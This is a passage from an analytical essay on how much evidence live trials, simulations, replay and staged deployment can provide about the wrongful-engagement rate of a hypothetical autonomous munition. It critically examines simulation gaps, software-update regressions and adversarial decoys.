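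Simulation cannot reduce the number of live trials needed if none of them fails. Suppose the bettor wants to disprove the claim that the munition's p is 1%. If the claim were true, clean engagements would be nearly certain, so a fair bet on one would return only $1.01 for each dollar staked. A bettor who staked everything each time would turn $1 into just over $20 after 299 clean engagements, the same number of trials that the zero-failure formula requires. Nobody can stake more than everything, so even a perfect simulator could not bring the number below 299. Chen and Weng's method would need slightly more, because they cap the stake just below the maximum so that one failure does not bankrupt the bettor.

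### What simulation is good for

A simulated failure is useful even if nobody knows how large the gap between simulation and reality is. Engineers can examine the scene, check whether the real weapon makes the same mistake, and fix it if so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving program, Autoware Universe, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and passed 6 of 14 basic driving tests. It also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

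Simulation could help the munition in the same way. Suppose its real p is 2% because it mistakes pipe lorries for launchers. Simulations might reveal this within days, and a fix that brought p down to 0.1% would cut the average number of wrongful engagements in the 10,000-engagement campaign from 200 to 10. The 300 live trials that follow would still support a limit no lower than 1%, but far fewer people would die. I think this is the best argument for large-scale simulation, and it doesn't depend on any claim about ultra-high reliability.

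Simulation also covers scenes too dangerous to stage, and DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as limits on live testing. DOT&E says it needs an adequate set of accredited simulations with documented limitations to judge whether American missile defences would work. Such simulators need continuing investment. The F-35 fighter's simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, uses a model of the aircraft. DOT&E reported in 2026 that the programme had contracted for only one more delivery of that model after the following software release, and called this unacceptable.

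Testers can also use simulations to decide which live trials to run. Scenes that look safe in simulation may still cause real failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that uses a few real tests to find where the simulator is wrong, and adjusts the search as results come in. Live trials chosen this way are more likely to expose a fault than trials chosen at random, but they aren't a random sample of the operational profile, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them directly.

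Matched trials can also include passes that a seeker makes while mounted under an aircraft, which testers then rebuild in the simulator. If a programme matched 2,260 independent passes, about as many as StormBreaker's seeker made, and found no disagreement about what to attack, it would limit the gap in recognition to about 0.13%, compared with 1% from 300 live engagements. But a recording cannot show what the seeker would have seen if the munition had turned towards the van and dived. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about recorded drives, and add that agreement between components does not guarantee agreement between whole systems.

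### Limiting the ratio instead of the gap

The strongest argument that simulations can support an ultra-high reliability claim replaces the gap with a ratio. Suppose the manufacturer can show that the real failure rate is at most R times the simulated one. Then

p ≤ R × s

and extra simulations do lower the limit on p. With R at 3, the 10 million clean runs support a p below 0.9 in a million, which meets the manufacturer's claim. Even a poor simulator would do, because testers could make up for a large R with more runs:

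| Real failure rate is at most | Clean simulated engagements needed to show p is below one in a million |
|---|---|
| The simulated rate | 3 million |
| 10 times the simulated rate | 30 million |
| 100 times the simulated rate | 300 million |
| 1,000 times the simulated rate | 3 billion |

Rare-event methods could make even the last row affordable. The dispute is then over whether anyone can defend a value of R.

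In traffic simulated by Liu and colleagues, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in five years of real crash records from Michigan. However, this comparison validates the model of human drivers, not the driverless car under test. There are also no comparable real-world records for a new weapon that selects its own targets.

Other researchers take a limit on the gap between simulation and reality as an input. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) gives formulas for adjusting a bound calculated from simulated runs when reality differs by a stated amount. Chen and Weng object that the result holds only if that amount is right, and that a cautious choice makes the bound much weaker. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds the measured difference between simulator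 and hardware to the simulator as uncertainty, then samples runs from it. It uses the same zero-failure formula, and the resulting confidence applies to the simulator with that uncertainty added.

The obvious way to measure R, the ratio of the real failure rate to the simulated one, is to stage scenes so difficult that failures are common. Suppose the simulator predicts 25 wrongful engagements in 300 such scenes, and the live trials produce 30. This supports an R below about 1.6 for those scenes. Combining that bound with the 10 million failure-free simulated runs, the manufacturer might then claim that p, the real probability of a wrongful engagement, is below 0.5 in a million.

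But suppose ice on the seeker window causes one wrongful engagement in 10,000, and the simulator doesn't model ice. The real p is then at least 100 in a million, about 200 times the claimed limit, but the staged trials have a 97% chance of including no such failure. If the simulator omits a cause of failure, the simulated rate can be zero when the real rate isn't, and then no value of R is large enough.

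The evidence that would settle the question is a representative sample of real failures. Call m the share of them that the simulator fails to reproduce. The gap g is then m × p, and substituting this into p ≤ s + g gives

p ≤ s/(1 − m)

so R is 1/(1 − m). If the manufacturer had 20 real wrongful engagements from the conditions of use and the simulator reproduced all 20, the zero-failure formula would put m below about 14% and R below about 1.2. Twenty failures would be enough, but at a rate of one in a million the army would need about 20 million real engagements to collect them.

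Failures of an earlier, worse version are easier to collect, but engineers will have fixed their causes, so they learn little from them about the causes that remain. Failures staged on a range are not representative either, because somebody had to think of them first. Engineers also have little basis for extending a trained recogniser's results to conditions they didn't test. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, says that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input, and that no underlying theory supports extrapolating outside the tested region.

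A buyer can still ask for evidence that makes a large R less likely. Lambertenghi and colleagues want developers to compare matched runs near the pass-fail boundary, where a small modelling error can change the verdict, using data not used to tune the simulator. They also want developers to report disagreements in both directions. They cite United Nations guidelines on automated vehicles, under which developers should justify any conclusion beyond the scenarios they have compared. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues could compare their simulator with logs of real driving, while the maker of the munition would mostly have staged flights for comparison.

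Past weapons tests suggest that R could be large. Armies underestimated the M85 bomblet's field dud rate by a factor of about five or more, even though they tested it live. DOT&E reported for 2024 that tests under realistic operational conditions routinely reveal new ways for weapons to fail. A simulator built before those tests would have included such failures only if its designers had already thought of them.

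## Does failure-free evidence survive a software update or a change of battlefield?

Live trials, which no simulator can replace, go out of date because a count of failure-free trials strictly applies only to one version of a weapon in one operational profile. IEC 61508, the electronics safety standard, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*.

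Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain why similar conditions are not enough for failure-free evidence to carry over. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and developers' operating records usually leave it out. If a new setting occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the record.

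### One version at a time

If a fleet completes 1,000 engagements between software releases, no version's own record can support a limit on its failure probability below about 0.3%. After ten releases without a wrongful engagement, the manufacturer will want to quote 10,000 clean engagements and a limit of 0.03%. That limit holds only for the average of the ten versions. If one version had a failure probability of 0.3% and the other nine had zero, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. The army will be using the latest version, which could be the one with the 0.3% failure probability.

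Showing that a single software version fails no more than once in a million engagements takes three million engagements without a failure. Ukraine's drones made about 200,000 hits in June 2026, and at that pace the test would take 15 months without a software change. An army whose enemy keeps changing its jamming and decoys could hardly wait that long to update its software.

Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that the standard's rule is too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is difficult to work out how relevant.

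### Updates that improve the average and break old cases

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a classifier got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. An update can have a high negative flip rate and still lower the overall error rate, as long as it fixes more cases than it breaks.

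Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, taught image classifiers additional categories and measured how well they still recognized the original ones. In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. For every 10,000 images from those categories, the update fixed 937 errors but introduced 614 new ones.

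Ricci and colleagues explain that each new category reduces the margin between existing ones, so a small shift in a boundary can cause an image to be misclassified. Teaching the invented munition to recognise a new type of launcher could therefore change how it treats vans. Training designed to prevent flips helps only partly. In another ImageNet experiment, their method cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%.

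Flips also occur without new categories. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together, the obvious way to use new data, produces a high negative flip rate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that a new version may still classify an object correctly but be easier to fool than the old one.

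Updates to language models also break things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave old and new versions of several models the same 164 programming tasks. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of them, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved, which is at least 8% in every case. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in an answer, but no sign was best for every kind of task or every update.

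These percentages don't transfer to a munition's recogniser, which must make far fewer errors to be usable, but the pattern is still a problem. A developer who halves p from 0.1% to 0.05% may have fixed every old error and introduced new ones in scenes that the old version handled correctly. The old version's failure-free record consists of such scenes.

### Regression tests, replay and confined changes

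The American directive requires regression tests after a change. An evaluator who treats these tests as evidence about p must assume that the test scenes are a fair sample of those in which the new version might err. Retraining makes this assumption harder to defend, because testers tend to choose scenes around faults they already know, and retraining can introduce errors anywhere. Even a fair sample of 300 scenes gives testers only a 26% chance of catching an update that introduces an error in one scene in 1,000.

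Replay runs the new version on sensor data that the old one recorded in use. If the fleet recorded 10,000 engagements and the new version makes no wrongful decision on any of them, the upper limit on its rate of wrongful decisions is about 0.03%. The archive also grows with every release. Replay looks like the most promising way to carry evidence over, because the scenes are real.

But the evaluator must believe that the recordings contain what the new version would have seen. If the new version ignores a launcher that the old one attacked, it would have flown on and met vehicles that nobody recorded. She must also believe that the developers didn't train the new version on the same recordings. They will want to, since combat footage is probably their best training data. But a network's success on its own training images is weak evidence that it will succeed on others. The manufacturer could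 hold back part of the archive for testing, but each time it rejected a version that failed on that part, later versions would fit it a little better.

A proof can show that a software update affects only part of the system. If engineers rewrite the abort logic and prove that the recogniser's code, weights and inputs are unchanged, the recogniser's failure-free record still applies, provided the evaluator believes the proof covers everything the two parts share, such as memory and processor time. This argument fails if the recogniser is retrained, because retraining can change every weight in the network.

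### Believing that the new version is no worse

An evaluator can also skip the details of the change and state how confident she is that it did not make the system worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much such a belief supports confidence in the new system. In one example, the evaluator is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is below 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

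| Clean trials of the new system | Failure probability she must allow for |
|---|---|
| none | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A few trials remove most of the doubt about the update. But, as with a single system, the figure never falls below the limit she believes in, here 0.1%, unless she gives the old system some chance of never failing. If that chance is 50%, which few people would defend for a learned recogniser, the figure drops to 37 in a million after 10,000 clean trials.

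Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who is certain the new system is at least as good as the old one can still be too optimistic if she uses her probability distribution for the old system as the prior for the new one. In another of their examples, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million after 100,000 failure-free trials, while the worst case consistent with her beliefs is 26 in a million. The new system may be better only where the old one was bad, which could make it mediocre instead, and failure-free trials take longer to rule out a mediocre system than a bad one.

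A longer failure-free record for the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. In driverless-car examples from Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new version peaks when the old one has driven roughly 500 million miles without a death, and then declines. This can happen because the beliefs assumed in those examples allow for a superb old version whose successor just misses the requirement.

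Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by assuming a stronger belief. The evaluator assigns a probability, φ, that the change did no harm, and φ stays the same however good the old version was. In the case they studied, φ is higher than her prior confidence in either version. If the old version has an unlimited failure-free record, the earlier formula for a single system, with φ replacing the prior confidence θ, gives her worst-case confidence in the new version. The table applies this formula to the claim of one in a million, with the believed value, ε, again at one in ten million.

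| Belief that the update did no harm, φ | Clean trials of the new version needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

The conclusion now depends on φ. The developer's history cannot justify a φ of 95%, because nobody can tell whether an update raised p from one in a million to two in a million, so nobody can count the harmless updates. If they could be counted, 59 in a row would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the developer's updates do harm.

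Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider the strong belief suitable when engineers have analysed both designs and shown that the new one must be safer, for example because it adds an independent safety monitor. A weaker belief suits a replacement that comes from a generally better development process. A retrained recogniser fits the second case, because its developer may know that retrained versions usually do better on average, but not that this one makes errors only where its predecessor did.

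An army could come closer to the strong belief by keeping the old recogniser on board and letting the munition attack only when both versions agree. The pair can then wrongly attack an object only if the old version would have wrongly attacked it too. Sheng and Lu tried a related method with language models, sending risky inputs back to the old version.

The munition then couldn't attack any new type of launcher that the old version doesn't recognise, and recognising new types may have been the reason for the update. Its p per engagement could still rise, because if the new version rejects a real launcher that the old one would have attacked, the munition flies on, assesses more vehicles and may reach a van that both versions mistake for a launcher.

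### New terrain and an enemy who looks for failures

A failure-free record can also lose its value when the software stays the same but the conditions of use change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform, part of the guidance equipment, from Ariane 4, and the first Ariane 5 broke up shortly after launch in 1996. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a famous case of engineers wrongly believing that the new conditions were no worse than the old.

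Testers can guard against a change of terrain by making the trials harder than actual use. Suppose the munition errs in 1% of foggy engagements and 0.01% of clear ones. If half the trials are in fog, p is about 0.5% on the test range and about 0.11% in a campaign with 10% fog, so an upper limit on p from the range trials is cautious. Salako and colleagues explain that this argument requires the error rate within each type of scene to stay the same and testers to know which types are harder. If the campaign moves to a valley where 80% of engagements are in fog, p rises to 0.8% and the limit from the range is no longer cautious.

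An enemy can undermine both conditions by using an effective decoy more often and by creating scenes that no tester has imagined. Unlike weather or traffic, an enemy searches for the munition's weaknesses. If one scene in 100,000 makes the munition attack the wrong thing, a test of 300 trials has a 99.7% chance of never including such a scene. An enemy who captures an intact munition can run its recogniser against millions of images, find such a scene and build it wherever the munitions are searching for targets. In those places p could rise from one in 100,000 to nearly 1.

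A failure-free test record puts an upper bound on how often scenes that make the weapon fail arise by chance. It can't show that no such scenes exist, and an enemy may need only one to cause a failure.

The methods for carrying evidence over do not account for an opponent who adapts. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, says that the models "assume a stationary world" and sets aside deliberate attacks on driverless cars with the remark "Let's walk before trying to run." An army has to face such attacks from the start. When a new decoy appears, it can retrain the recogniser and lose much of its evidence, or keep the old software and continue to cite a record that consists mostly of engagements from before the decoy.

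### Widening use in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask how likely the next period of use is to pass without a failure, a more modest question than how low the failure probability p is. An operator can start on a small scale and use each failure-free stage to justify a larger one.

The evaluator needs a prior belief that the system will never fail, or that it fails so rarely that the risk over the next stage is negligible. If she is 90% sure that it will never fail, then after any clean run she can be at least 94% sure of no failure over a further run five times as long. The table's first two columns come from Bishop and colleagues and keep the chance of a clean next stage at about 95%. The last column applies their figures to the munition, starting from its 300 clean trials.

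| Prior belief that the system never fails | Next stage, compared with all clean use so far | Stages needed to reach 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 times as long | 2 |
| 82% | the same length | 6 |
| 72% | half as long | 9 |
| 50% | a fifth as long | 20 |
| 10% | a twenty-fifth as long | 90 |

The small risks add up. With a 50% prior, each of the 20 stages has about a 95% chance of being clean, but the chance that all 20 are clean is only about 54%. Staged use lets the army stop early, but it does not make the munition more reliable. If p is 0.1%, a campaign of 10,000 engagements would average ten wrongful ones, while an army that stopped at the first would have only one.

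That works only if somebody notices the first one in time. With a 92% prior, the first stage after the trials is 1,500 engagements, which would take about five and a half hours at Ukraine's June 2026 pace. Investigators would have little chance to examine those strikes before the next stage of 9,000 began.

The prior belief can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software, though expensively verified, had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start. A single failure would invalidate the whole argument, and repairs may not restore it, because fixing a learned system may move its failure probability up and down without clearly improving it.

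The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend it for vehicles such as self-driving trucks in mines. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the short periods between upgrades. Autonomous weapons are a harder case than cars, because wider use brings new terrain and gives the enemy more examples to study.

### What robotaxi fleets can count and armies often can't

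Strigini remarks that staged use resembles what driverless-car companies already do. It can produce a lot of evidence. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Because the software was updated over the years it took to accumulate those miles, the record reflects average performance across versions rather than the performance of the current release. But minor crashes are common enough that a much worse release should show up in the figures fairly soon.

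All this depends on somebody recording the crashes. After a collision, the car, its sensor logs and any witnesses are usually still there. Even so, judging a driverless car's decisions takes a lot of work. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts would assess a safety monitor that decides when a car should brake. They log each decision with the sensor data behind it, then establish what the right decision was. If the car braked, they have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't, because a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary.

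A munition's strike destroys the munition and any recording still on board. Its users learn what it hit only if it transmitted video or somebody reaches the wreckage, which may lie in enemy territory. The statistics are valid only if somebody notices every failure, and few armies could ensure that in combat.

The missing records are also unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose an army has usable video from 7,000 of its 10,000 attacks, and none shows a wrongful attack. If the other 3,000 were similar, p would be below about 0.04%. But jamming can both cut off the video and make the munition err. If all 3,000 unseen attacks hit the wrong target, p would be 30%, and the usable video would still show no wrongful attacks.

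Investigators could narrow this gap by visiting the sites of 300 unseen strikes, chosen at random. If all 300 had hit their intended targets, the limit would fall to about 1% for the unseen group and about 0.3% for the whole campaign. Investigators would have to reach every site, because any they skipped would probably be the most heavily defended, where jamming is also likely to be worst.
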